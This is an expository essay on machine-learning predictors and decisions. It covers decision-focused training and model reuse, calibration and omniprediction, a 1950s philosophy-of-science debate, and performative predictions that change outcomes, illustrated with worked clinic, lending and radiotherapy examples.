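A model that always outputs 70 is perfect for the shop's first problem but the worst of the three for its second. An accurate forecast of average demand is not the best of the three for either problem. The shop could work out how much to order for each problem from the whole distribution of demand, but not from any one of these numbers alone.

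Liu gives an example in which a different kind of information is lost. Three types of customer have different patterns of demand but the same 70% quantile of 10 units. For a shop that needs the 70% quantile, the three types are interchangeable, so a method that groups customers by the decision they lead to should put them together. A shop with a different profit margin would need to tell them apart. The problem becomes harder with several products. Liu describes cases, from joint work with Er, in which no single forecast of demand leads to the best order. Whether a richer kind of predictor could serve many different losses at once is a separate question.

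### Two predictions that tie in training

In the newsvendor problem, the two decisions needed different facts about demand. Xu and colleagues show that reusing a predictor can also fail when both decisions are linear, even though knowing the true average would have been enough for both.

They return to the decision between −1/2 and 1/2, and let the cost *c* be equally likely to take any value between 1 and 2, so its true average is 1.5. The SPO+ loss is 0 whenever the prediction is at least *c*/2, which is never more than 1, so every prediction of 1 or more has an average SPO+ loss of 0. By this measure, a prediction of 100 is as good as a prediction of 1.5. This is harmless if the firm only has to decide whether to buy or sell, because both predictions lead it to sell.

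A second decision, which is not in the paper, shows how the tie could matter. The firm has a contract to buy one megawatt-hour at the market price, and it can cancel for a fee of 3. Keeping the contract costs 1.5 on average, so the firm should keep it. A firm that relied on the prediction of 100 would cancel and pay 3, which is 1.5 more than keeping the contract costs on average.

| Prediction | Average SPO+ loss in the first decision | Choice in the second decision | Average loss compared with the best choice |
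|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.125 | Keep the contract | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | Keep the contract | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | Pay the fee | 1.5 |

The prediction of 0.75 scores worst in training, but it leads to the right choice in both decisions. More data would not help to separate 1.5 from 100, because they tie over the whole distribution, not just in a sample. Squared error would separate them, since it averages about 0.08 for the prediction of 1.5 and about 9,700 for the prediction of 100.

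A prediction as extreme as 100 is unlikely in such a simple case. Training that began near 0 would tend to stop close to 1, which also leads to the right second decision. But if a model output 100 for some input, perhaps as a side effect of adjusting its weights for other inputs, the SPO+ loss for that input would not correct it.

Xu and colleagues also work out when such ties occur. When costs are symmetric around their average, SPO+ has the true average as its unique minimiser only if every shift in the costs that could matter to the decision would sometimes change which decision is best. The electricity example does not meet this condition, because the firm should sell at any price from 1 to 2, and raising the price only makes selling more attractive. If the price followed a bell curve, which also gives some probability to negative values, only the true average would minimise SPO+. Elmachtoub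 and Grigas had already proved that result for bell curves and similar distributions. Decision-focused training can therefore recover the same averages as ordinary training, provided the costs in the first use vary enough to change the best decision.

### What happens when researchers change the decision

Lee, Jin and Lee (2026) report the most direct test of reuse in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*. They trained models to predict the costs of 40 streets on a square grid, for trips from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. They then used these models, without retraining, for trips between the other two corners. The rules that generated the costs stayed the same.

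All the models were linear. The true costs were a polynomial function of the features, and a higher degree made the relationship less linear. The table gives the regret as a percentage of the cost of the best routes, averaged over five runs. PEAR, the decision-focused method introduced in the paper, starts from the ordinary prediction error and filters out the parts that don't affect the decision.

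| Training method | Degree 2, original trip | Degree 2, new trip | Degree 8, original trip | Degree 8, new trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.14% | 0.14% | 15.4% | 14.0% |
| SPO+ | 0.12% | 9.4% | 4.4% | 43.4% |
| PEAR | 0.10% | 0.3% | 4.2% | 21.4% |

At degree 2, the squared-error and SPO+ models chose routes of indistinguishable quality on the original trip, but on the new trip the SPO+ model's regret was more than 60 times as high. At degree 8, where a linear model fits badly, SPO+ training cut regret on the original trip by more than two-thirds, but on the new trip the same model's regret was three times that of the squared-error model.

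Lee and colleagues suggest that the decision-focused models had memorised good paths instead of learning costs that they could transfer. This could happen if, for example, a model added 10 to its cost estimate for each of the two streets that leave the top-left corner. Every route that starts there uses exactly one of them, so all the estimated totals would rise by 10 and the ranking would stay the same. Training on those trips would never correct the error. But a trip between the other two corners can pass through the top-left corner, using both streets, and the estimated cost of that route would be 20 too high.

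Other changes did less damage. In the knapsack problem, the software picks the most valuable set of items that fits under a weight limit. Lee and colleagues trained models with a limit of 50% of the items' total weight. At degree 8, the SPO+ model had a regret of 0.8%, against 2.3% for the squared-error model. SPO+ still had lower regret when they changed the limit to 30% (2.0% against 4.3%) and 70% (1.2% against 2.0%), but slightly higher regret at 90% (3.1% against 2.7%). They think the advantage mostly carried over because a knapsack decision depends mainly on how the items rank by value, and a ranking that works for one limit is often good enough for another.

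Xu and colleagues tested reuse on real data, and the results were mixed:

- **Portfolio.** Models chose investments across 48 industries with at most 10% in any one of them, and the researchers then raised the cap to 12%. The models' typical prediction errors differed by a factor of almost seven, from 0.13 to 0.88. Their regret under the new cap was nearly identical, between 0.0151 and 0.0152.
- **KuaiRec.** On this recommendation dataset, models had to pick the best 5, 10 or 15 items for each user. A linear model trained with SPO+ had a larger prediction error than one trained for accuracy (72 against 59), but it made better choices for all three list lengths. For lists of 15, its regret was 76.9, against 82.7.
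- **Energy storage.** Models scheduled storage over 48 periods a day, under the original prices and two versions that the researchers had tilted. The accurate model had the lower average regret on the original prices (71,100 against 73,100) and after the smaller tilt. SPO+ was ahead after the larger tilt (48,300 against 51,100), although its results varied by more than this between runs.

In the portfolio and KuaiRec studies, large prediction errors did not make reuse noticeably worse. In the storage study, the SPO+ model did best relative to its rival after the biggest change, the opposite of what someone worried about reuse would expect. Average prediction error is not a reliable guide to regret either. Another decision-focused method in the storage study had a smaller prediction error than SPO+ (75 against 111) but roughly 8 to 16 times the regret.

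Xu and colleagues prove theorems about which predictions minimise SPO+, but state that they prove no general result about transfer. They treat the claim that more accurate predictions transfer better to a different decision as a hypothesis to be tested in each application.

The two papers' results probably differ because they changed their decisions by different amounts. Raising a cap from 10% to 12% leaves most choices between investments unchanged, and a list of the best 10 items needs much the same ranking as a list of the best 5. But sending the driver between different corners creates route comparisons that training never included. This explanation fits Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues' work on boundaries, but nobody has yet turned it into a test that a developer could run before reusing a model.

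### What a good record in one decision can certify

Success in one decision therefore does not guarantee that a predictor will work for another. In the electricity example, the firm could rely on the prediction of 100 for a million sales without a mistake, and nothing in that record would show that the prediction was unsuitable for the contract. Low regret depends on both the predictor and the decision, much as a risk model's sensitivity depends on both the model and the threshold.

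This supports the weak use view but not the strong one. If a predictor's estimates are close to the true average costs for some population, it has low regret for that population in every linear decision whose options are known and not too far apart. A developer can make that claim about the weights before knowing which of those decisions a customer has in mind. The claim covers only the customer's own costs, not harm to anyone else.

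Developers can catch this problem by testing the predictions as well as the decisions. Comparing the prediction of 100 with a week of actual prices would reveal it at once. They may also be able to make the predictions accurate without making the decisions much worse. In the KuaiRec study, adding a small penalty for inaccuracy to the SPO+ loss reduced the prediction error from 72 to 58, slightly below that of the model trained for accuracy alone, and raised the regret by less than 1%.

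## Whether one predictor can serve every decision

A shop that orders stock needs the whole distribution of demand, because its best order changes with its costs. For a yes-or-no outcome such as hospital readmission, a single probability specifies the whole distribution. If a patient's probability of readmission is 30%, the probability of no readmission is 70%.

The strongest formal reply to the use view rests on the idea that one predictor can serve every decision. If a model output the true probability for every patient, given what is in the hospital's records, the clinic and the insurer could each combine that number with their own losses to find their best action. So could a user unknown to the developer. The developer could then call the weights good for every decision without knowing what those decisions were. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, give the example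 of a prediction about an infectious disease, which might inform whether a person should go for a walk or go to work in a nursing home. Doctors may also invent treatments after the model is finished, with risks that nobody could have built into its training.

Developers usually cannot learn the true probabilities, but Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) show in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* that serving every user perfectly requires them. If *D* is the average gap between the forecasts and the true probabilities, the worst-off user loses at least *D*²/210 and at most 2*D*, on a scale where losses run from 0 to 1. Serving every user almost perfectly therefore requires a small *D*. If the probability can vary with *k* features in any gradual way, halving the smallest error a developer can guarantee takes about 2ᵏ⁺² times as much data, or 4,096 times as much with ten features.

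Researchers have therefore looked for weaker standards that a developer can meet.

### Calibration and swap regret

Calibration, the oldest of these standards, means, for example, that it should rain on about 20% of the days with a 20% forecast of rain. It has an exact meaning for decisions, which involves *swap regret*, the amount a decision-maker could have gained by replacing one action with another every time she took it, for instance by taking an umbrella on every day she left it at home.

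Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, illustrate swap regret with forecasts of a 20% chance of rain on half of all days and 80% on the other half. A woman takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 50%, and scores 1 if her choice suits the weather and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecasts are calibrated, she scores 0.8 on average, and swapping one action for the other wouldn't help her. But if it rains on 60% of the days with a 20% forecast, she averages 0.4 on those days, when taking the umbrella would have averaged 0.6. Swapping would gain her 0.2 on half of all days, so her swap regret is 0.1.

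Foster and Vohra observed in the 1990s that forecasts are calibrated if and only if nobody who trusts them has any swap regret, whatever decision they face. If it rains on 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, the best action for a 20% chance of rain is also the best action for those days. Conversely, any miscalibrated forecast produces swap regret when the task is to name a number and the penalty is its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 for rain and 0 for dry. Someone who trusts a forecast of 20% names 0.2. If it rains on 60% of such days, their average penalty is 0.40, whereas naming 0.6 would reduce it to 0.24.

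Miscalibrated forecasts may not harm every user. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe forecasts of a 40% chance of rain on days when it rains 20% of the time, and 60% on days when it rains 80% of the time. Each forecast is off by 20 percentage points, but someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50% makes the same choices as she would with the correct numbers. To measure the harm to other users, Hu and Wu define the *Calibration Decision Loss*, or CDL, as the most a user could gain, in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, if each forecast were replaced with how often the event actually happened after that forecast.

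A gambler does much worse than the umbrella-carrier with these forecasts. He can bet on rain, bet on a dry day, or keep a sure 0.61, and a winning bet pays 1. If he trusts a forecast of 40%, he expects a bet on a dry day to pay 0.6 on average, so he keeps the 0.61. The bet would actually pay 0.8 on average. By symmetry, he makes the same mistake on the other days, so he loses an average of 0.19 a day. The largest average daily loss over all decisions is 0.2, which is the CDL.

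CDL measured on a sample can be far from its true value, even when the sample is large. Bairaktari and colleagues consider perfectly calibrated forecasts spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In a finite sample, every forecast is a slightly different number with only one outcome attached to it, so the best replacement for each forecast in hindsight is the outcome itself. The measured CDL is then at least 1/9 however large the sample is, although the true value is 0. They propose that users round forecasts before acting on them, so that 31.2% and 33.8% might both count as 30% and each rounded value has many outcomes behind it. Their measure based on this rounding bounds swap regret for every decision, and a tester can estimate it from a sample at close to the best possible rate.

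### The same forecast for everyone

A predictor that gives every patient the hospital's average readmission risk of 30% is perfectly calibrated, and it tells nobody anything about individual patients.

Suppose half of the patients have a true risk of 5% and the other half 55%. The uniform forecast puts everyone above the 10% threshold for a home visit, so the clinic visits everybody, at a cost of 100 per patient. If the clinic could tell the two halves apart, it would visit only the second half, and its average cost would be 75, counting readmissions at 1,000 each. The insurer refuses anyone above 20%, so it turns everybody away, although it could have sold profitable policies to the low-risk half.

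Neither organisation has any swap regret. The clinic could only swap "visit everybody" for "visit nobody", which would cost 300 per patient. Swap regret compares a user's actions only with other actions she could have based on the same forecasts, so it can't reveal information that the forecasts leave out. Gopalan and colleagues call calibration by itself "a very weak property".

*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, is much more demanding because it requires calibration within every group in a stated collection as well as overall. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, gives the example of a hospital score that is calibrated overall but could still be too low for older patients and too high for younger ones. If equal numbers of older and younger patients scored 0.3, and 45% of the older ones and 15% of the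 younger ones came back, the overall rate would still be 30%. A developer could correct the score separately for a few groups that don't overlap. But a patient may be elderly, diabetic and registered at a particular clinic, and there may be far too many such combinations to list. Multicalibration algorithms therefore search for a group on which the score is wrong, correct the score for that group and search again, or achieve the same result by other means.

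The uniform 30% forecast fails this standard as soon as the collection includes any sizeable group with a different risk.

### Omnipredictors

Gopalan and colleagues showed that multicalibration, which says nothing about losses, yields good decisions for a wide range of them. They named a predictor with this property an *omnipredictor*. The definition has three parts:

- **The loss class** is the set of losses that future users might have.
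- **The rival class** is the set of rules for choosing actions that the predictor has to match. A rival may be designed for one particular loss.
- **The conversion step** turns a probability into an action for a given loss. It picks the action with the lowest expected loss, as the clinic does when it decides on a visit, and uses no further data.

A predictor is an omnipredictor if, for every loss in the class, the actions derived from its predictions have an average loss at most a small tolerance *ε* above the best rival's.

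A single ordinary classifier can't serve users who act at different levels of risk. In one example, the probability of an outcome is *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂), where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two features. Someone who acts above a 50% risk should act when *x*₁ is greater than *x*₂, and someone who acts above 10% should act when *x*₁ is greater than *x*₂/9. A developer who has learned only one of these boundaries has no simple way to find the other. An omnipredictor estimates the probability itself, so each user can apply their own threshold.

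The guarantee can hold even if the predictor's probabilities are not the true ones. In a simulated world where each patient's outcome is drawn at random using the predictor's probability, the converted actions are the best possible, because the conversion step chose them using those probabilities. If the real average loss from the converted actions is within 0.01 of its simulated value, and the same is true for each rival, then no rival's real average loss can be more than 0.02 lower than that of the converted actions. The predictor only has to be accurate about these averages, which is far easier than being accurate about each patient. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) uses this argument, which comes from earlier work by Gopalan and others.

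The result in *Omnipredictors* covers convex losses that don't change too abruptly, and rivals that include weighted sums of a few simple rules. *Omnipredictors* also points out that a multicalibrated predictor need not be an omnipredictor for non-convex losses, or against rivals that apply a cut-off to those simple rules.

### What it costs to learn one

The first methods needed a great deal of data. According to Okoroafor and colleagues, the data required by one 2023 method grew with 1/*ε*¹⁰, so halving the tolerance *ε* took about 1,000 times as much. For a single loss, the requirement grows with 1/*ε*², so halving the tolerance takes four times as much. Their own method achieves roughly the single-loss rate for every loss in a very broad class, including some non-convex ones, so serving all those users takes hardly more data than serving one.

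They managed this by requiring less than full calibration. Their predictor has to be right on average over all cases scoring below any given cut-off, whereas calibration requires this at each separate score. Gibbs and Tibshirani proved that methods designed to achieve multicalibration, which imposes the stronger requirement, need more data, with the usual measure of calibration error, than methods designed directly for good decisions.

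The method in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* produces a randomised predictor, which may give the same patient 20% on one occasion and 40% on the next. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, object that two identical people can then receive different predictions, and that the randomness makes auditing harder. They give an extreme example. Half of the cases never have the outcome and the other half always do. A predictor gives the first kind a score of 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second kind. Exactly a third of the cases that score 1/3 turn out positive, so the predictor is calibrated, although it could have been certain about every case. Fixing each case's score at 1/3 or 2/3 in advance would destroy the calibration. Noarov and Roth get round the problem by restricting the random scores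 more tightly for cases that appear often in the data, and only then fixing them. Their predictors give the same input the same score every time and still need no more data than the best randomised ones, apart from minor factors. (Gibbs and Tibshirani had already done this for users who all follow the forecast as though it were true.)

*Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to users, such as an intensive-care doctor and an actuary, who care about different patients as well as different losses. The data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million doubles that term. But the permitted error is inversely proportional to the square root of a group's share of the population, so for a group that makes up 1% of patients, it is ten times as large as for the whole population.

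Checking someone else's predictor can be harder than learning a good one. Okoroafor proves that for some collections of groups, a developer with a standard learning routine can efficiently train a multicalibrated predictor, but no efficient method can even roughly estimate the multicalibration error of an outside predictor, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. A regulator would face this estimation problem. A stricter version of the error, which allows a different group to count at each score, is easier to estimate, which matters for anyone who wants to use these results to certify predictors.

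### How much depends on the rivals

Balakrishnan and colleagues require the developer to specify the losses, groups and rivals in advance. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) uses a predictor that is badly wrong on average to show that the choice of rivals matters more than it may seem.

Suppose half of all patients return, in a pattern too complicated for any rival predictor to detect. The rivals can do no better than give everyone a 50% risk. A predictor that gives 100% to every patient who will return and 50% to every patient who won't is closer to the truth, so it does at least as well as the rivals for any user and counts as an omnipredictor. Yet its average forecast is 75% when the true rate is 50%. A clinic that relied on it would visit every patient who won't return, and omniprediction guarantees only that no rival would have done better.

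The guarantees also hold only on average over the population that supplied the data. They don't cover a hospital with different patients, unless those patients resemble one of the groups in the collection. The guarantees assume that forecasts don't change the outcomes, which is often untrue.

### Calibrated forecasts that steer people

A developer may have its own aims, and it can pursue them to some extent while keeping its scores calibrated. Suppose a company sells home visits to the clinic and also supplies the risk scores. Of 100 patients, 20 have a 20% risk and 80 have a 2% risk. Honest scores would lead the clinic to buy 20 visits. The company instead groups 24 of the low-risk patients with the 20 high-risk ones and gives all 44 the same score. On average 4.48 of them will return, so a score of 10.2% is calibrated, and it is just above the clinic's 10% threshold for buying a visit.

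| Scores | Visits | Expected total cost to the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| No scores, and no visits | 0 | 5,600 |
| 20% for 20 patients, 2% for 80 | 20 | 3,600 |
| 10.2% for 44 patients, 2% for 56 | 44 | 5,520 |

The company more than doubles its sales, and the clinic is barely better off than with no model. The clinic has no swap regret, because cancelling the 44 visits would cost it 4,480 in readmissions and save only 4,400.

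*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of strategy into an algorithm. From a set of candidate predictors, the algorithm finds one that is nearly the best for the sender, while those who receive the forecasts have almost no swap regret. The sender need not be selfish. In one of the paper's examples, a government forecasts growing conditions in a way that leads farmers to plant a wider variety of crops.

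A sender can influence decisions more if people tolerate slight miscalibration. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) study a sender who is allowed a fixed amount of calibration error and whose payoff depends only on the forecast and the action it leads to. The sender does best by pushing high probabilities up and low ones down, while staying accurate in the middle. They note that neural networks often show a similar pattern. This is little evidence that developers are manipulating forecasts, since networks can become overconfident in ordinary training.

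Stronger guarantees limit how far the company can steer the clinic's decisions. If the guarantee also compared the scores with the rule "visit the 20 high-risk patients", using the scores would cost the clinic 19.20 more per patient than following that rule, or 0.0192 on a scale where a readmission counts as 1. The scores would fail at a tolerance of 0.01 but pass at 0.02.

### Whose regret counts

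The most serious objection to the reply is that all of these results measure regret by the user's own loss. This objection applies even to a predictor that outputs the true probabilities.

A model might predict whether a person would send money to a fraudster who phoned. If a bank can phone the person first with a warning that costs 5 and always prevents a loss of 500, it should warn everyone whose probability of sending money is above 1%. If the fraudster's call also costs 5 and brings in 500 when it works, he has the same 1% threshold and should phone the same people. A better predictor makes both of them more successful, and neither has any regret.

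The developer can't exclude the fraudster by leaving his loss out of the loss class. If *y* is 1 for people who would pay and 0 for everyone else, the bank's loss equals the fraudster's loss plus 500 × *y*, whether or not the caller picks up the phone. That extra term doesn't depend on the action, so it never affects which action is best, and the bank and the fraudster face mathematically the same decision. Even where two losses do lead to different decisions, excluding one only removes the guarantee about how well its owner will do, and he can still read the probability. Gibbs and Tibshirani's guarantee, by contrast, covers every bounded payoff, so for each user it also covers someone who wants exactly the opposite.

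Omniprediction shows that a developer can establish, before knowing how weights will be used, that they contain the information a whole class of users would need. But this doesn't justify the phrase "aligned weights", because the bank and the fraudster value that information equally, as the weak use view would lead us to expect. The guarantee also covers only forecasts of an outcome. Gibbs and Tibshirani suggest that for a language model, the forecast could be the probability that its text contains an error, which would help a reader decide whether to trust it. Such a forecast could be accurate even if the text was very harmful.

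### Rudner and Jeffrey

Philosophers of science had a version of this dispute in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't leave ethics to other people. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

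Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a physician wants to vaccinate a child against polio and a veterinarian wants to vaccinate a monkey from the same batch. They can reasonably demand different levels of certainty that the batch contains no active virus. If the physician requires 99.999% and the veterinarian 99%, a batch that is 99.9% likely to be safe is good enough for the monkey but not for the child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will fail one of them, and always applying the strictest standard is wrong for everybody with less at stake. The scientist should report the 99.9% and let each of them convert it into a decision, the same step that *Omnipredictors* used 65 years later.

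Rudner had anticipated the reply. He wrote that reporting a probability of 99.9% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 99.9%, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. He seems to have been uneasy with this answer, because he listed Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. More recently, Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* has defended Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results.

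Jeffrey needed a satisfactory account of what makes a probability correct, and knew that he didn't have one. Calibration theory helps him a good deal, because it lets a developer do without such an account. She only has to accept that people who act on her forecasts will have little regret, which she can test against outcomes, even if she doesn't accept that a particular patient's probability really is 30%. The physician and the veterinarian can then each apply their own threshold without her needing to know what it is.

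But the developer still has to accept that the regret is small enough, so Rudner's argument applies here too. The guarantees express losses on a scale from 0 to 1, so the same tolerance allows different actual losses for different users. If the worst possible mistake is a loss of 5, as it might be with a belt buckle, a tolerance of 0.02 allows an average loss of 0.10 per item. If the worst mistake is a death that a regulator values at 5 million, it allows an average loss of 100,000 per dose. The developer also chooses which groups to include, and may have to accept ten times as much error for a group that makes up 1% of the population. She needs a view about whose mistakes matter to make these choices, even though she doesn't need to know anybody's threshold.

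## Predictions that change the outcome they predict

The guarantees for omnipredictors assume that acting on a forecast doesn't change the outcome, but the clinic acts on its forecasts to change the outcome. Suppose it starts visiting every patient who scores above its 10% threshold, and every visit works. Then no patient with a score of 30% comes back. An auditor who compared scores with outcomes would conclude that the model badly overestimates risk, and would find the largest errors among the patients whose risk the visits had reduced most.

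Researchers call a prediction *performative* when acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. This can make the prediction more likely to come true. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) give the example of a bank that charges an applicant more interest because a model rates the applicant as risky. The higher payments then make a default more likely.

The problem is older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that nobody could reliably forecast an economy, because people would react to any forecast they trusted. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered this argument by showing that at least one forecast will still be right after it is published, provided that a small change in the published forecast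 never makes the outcome jump. If the outcome is plotted against the forecast, with both running from 0 to 1, an unbroken curve from the left side of the square to the right must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

That argument covers a single number published to everybody. A machine-learning model makes a different forecast for each person, and it may be too simple to get them all right.

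### Stable models and optimal models

Write θ for a model's weights. Ordinary training assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a *distribution map*, *D*(θ), which gives the distribution of cases that results when somebody deploys the model with weights θ. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it causes:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(*Z*; θ) over cases *Z* drawn from *D*(θ).

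The loss ℓ can express any aim, but in most of this work it scores the forecast itself, for instance by its squared distance from the outcome. The weights appear twice in the formula, once in the loss and once in the data, so there are two ways for a model to be best:

- A model is **performatively stable** if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this model causes. Retraining on those data would return the same weights.
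- A model is **performatively optimal** if it has the lowest performative risk of all, with every rival judged on the data that the rival would cause.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their example can be adapted to loans. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of applicants. If it forecast a 50% risk of default for everyone, 62% of the first group and 38% of the second would default. (These rates are unrealistically high.) Each percentage point of forecast risk above 50% raises the applicant's interest rate, which raises the chance of default by a quarter of a point. Each point below 50% does the reverse.

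| Model | Forecast for the first group | Share who default | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original data | 62% | 65% | 0.2284 |
| Stable | 66% | 66% | 0.2244 |
| Optimal | 74% | 68% | 0.2212 |

The figures for the second group are the mirror image. The optimal model predicts 74% in the first group when 68% default, yet it has the lowest error because it pushes the two groups further apart, and outcomes are easier to predict when they are further from 50%. Compared with the stable model, it causes two more defaults per hundred applicants in the first group and two fewer in the second. "Optimal" means only that the forecasts score best on the data they cause. The loss in this example doesn't measure whether the extra defaults are good for anybody.

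Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways of lowering performative risk. Learning fits the model to the existing data, while steering changes the data. Judged by learning alone, moving from the stable model to the optimal one is a mistake, since it raises the error on the stable model's data from 0.2244 to 0.2308. But the move also changes the data, and the optimal model's error on the changed data is 0.2212. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the bank never finds a reason in its own records to try anything else.

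Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability is a property of a single model, so its deployer, such as a bank, can test for it by retraining on current data. But to establish that a model is optimal, the deployer has to know how the world would have responded to every other model.

Retraining is the usual way to cope with data that keep shifting. In the loan example, a bank that starts with a forecast of 62% moves to 65%, then 65.75%, and closes in on 66%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model whenever

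ε < γ/β,

where ε limits how far the data move when the weights change, γ is how sharply the loss curves, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes. If the feedback is stronger than this, retraining may never settle. Suppose drivers all avoid a road when the forecast chance of a jam is at least 50%, and all take it otherwise. The retrained model alternates between forecasting a certain jam and a clear road, and it is wrong every time.

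### When harm makes a model look more accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) gives a medical example. A medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the side effects are severe, experts advise the centre to treat fewer people. It decides to treat only the patients likely to live longest, assuming the side effects are worth it for them. Its researchers train a model on past records to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops treating them.

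But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. In the paper's example, slow-growing tumours don't respond at all, so the centre now treats only the patients who can't benefit. Patients with fast-growing tumours go untreated and die sooner than they used to. The model already predicted worse outcomes for them, so it now separates the two groups better than before.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues measure this separation with the *AUC*, the area under a standard accuracy curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who survived has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. They call a model and its threshold *self-fulfilling* if the AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and *harmful* to a group if that group's outcomes are worse than under the earlier policy.

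Some invented survival rates show how the two can go together. Suppose the centre has 500 patients with slow tumours and 500 with fast ones. In the slow group, 70% survive six months with radiotherapy and 65% without it. In the fast group, 50% survive with it and 30% without.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Six-month survivors out of 1,000 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 600 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow tumours | 500 | 0.70 |
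| Only patients with fast tumours | 575 | 0.58 |
| Nobody | 475 | 0.68 |

The predictor is the same in every row, and it always scores slow tumours higher. With only two scores, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of deaths that occurred in patients with fast tumours. When all patients are treated, those shares are 350 out of 600 and 250 out of 400, which average about 60%. When only patients with slow tumours are treated, both shares are 70%, so the AUC is also 70%.

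If the centre has to halve its treatments, either 25 or 100 fewer patients will survive, depending on which policy it uses. The policy that loses 100 has the highest AUC in the table and the other has the lowest, so a team that monitored only the AUC would keep the policy with fewer survivors.

A rise in AUC isn't always a bad sign. If the centre had previously treated nobody, starting to treat the patients with slow tumours would raise the number of survivors from 475 to 500, and the AUC would rise too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out all the combinations for a model with one yes-or-no feature, in a place that used to treat either everybody or nobody:

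| Decision rule | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a high risk of a bad outcome | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with a high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat everybody | Harm | Benefit |

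An auditor who had the weights and both AUCs, but did not know the decision rule or the earlier policy, could not tell whether using the model harmed or helped patients. Knowing the model's accuracy on the old data would not help, because the result does not depend on it. This is a serious problem for the common practice of validating a model on past patients and then using it in a treatment protocol.

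In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models even where the treatment worked about equally well for both groups, and in some settings the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Doctors also apply the rule in real medicine. They use prognostic scores, such as the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, partly to avoid giving treatment they expect to be futile. The paper doesn't show that this practice has harmed anyone.

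The table is less useful in a hospital that already treats some patients and not others, as most do, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave that case to future work. Their main recommendation, which doesn't depend on the table, is a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen care-givers, withholds it from others, and compares how the two groups' patients fare.

### What calibration can reveal

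The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Calibration also depends on the predicted probabilities, so it may seem to give a better warning. A model trained while the centre treated everybody would forecast 70% survival for patients with slow tumours and 50% for those with fast ones. If the centre then stopped treating fast tumours, only 30% of those patients would survive, and a calibration check would detect the difference.

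The calibration check also fails when a model helps patients. If the centre had treated nobody, the model would have predicted 30% survival for fast tumours. If doctors then started treating those patients, 50% would survive, and the model would be as badly calibrated as in the harmful case.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in their setting. Suppose a model is calibrated on the historical data. It remains calibrated after deployment only if, for each group of patients, either the treatment stays the same or the treatment makes no difference. A model that is calibrated both before and after has therefore changed nothing that matters, and they call such a model useless for treatment decisions. (With many kinds of patient behind each score, harm to some could in principle cancel out benefit to others, and the forecasts would still look right.)

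However, if the old forecasts were calibrated, they show how each group fared under the old policy. As long as nothing else has changed, survival below the forecast suggests that the new policy harmed the group, and survival above it suggests that the policy helped.

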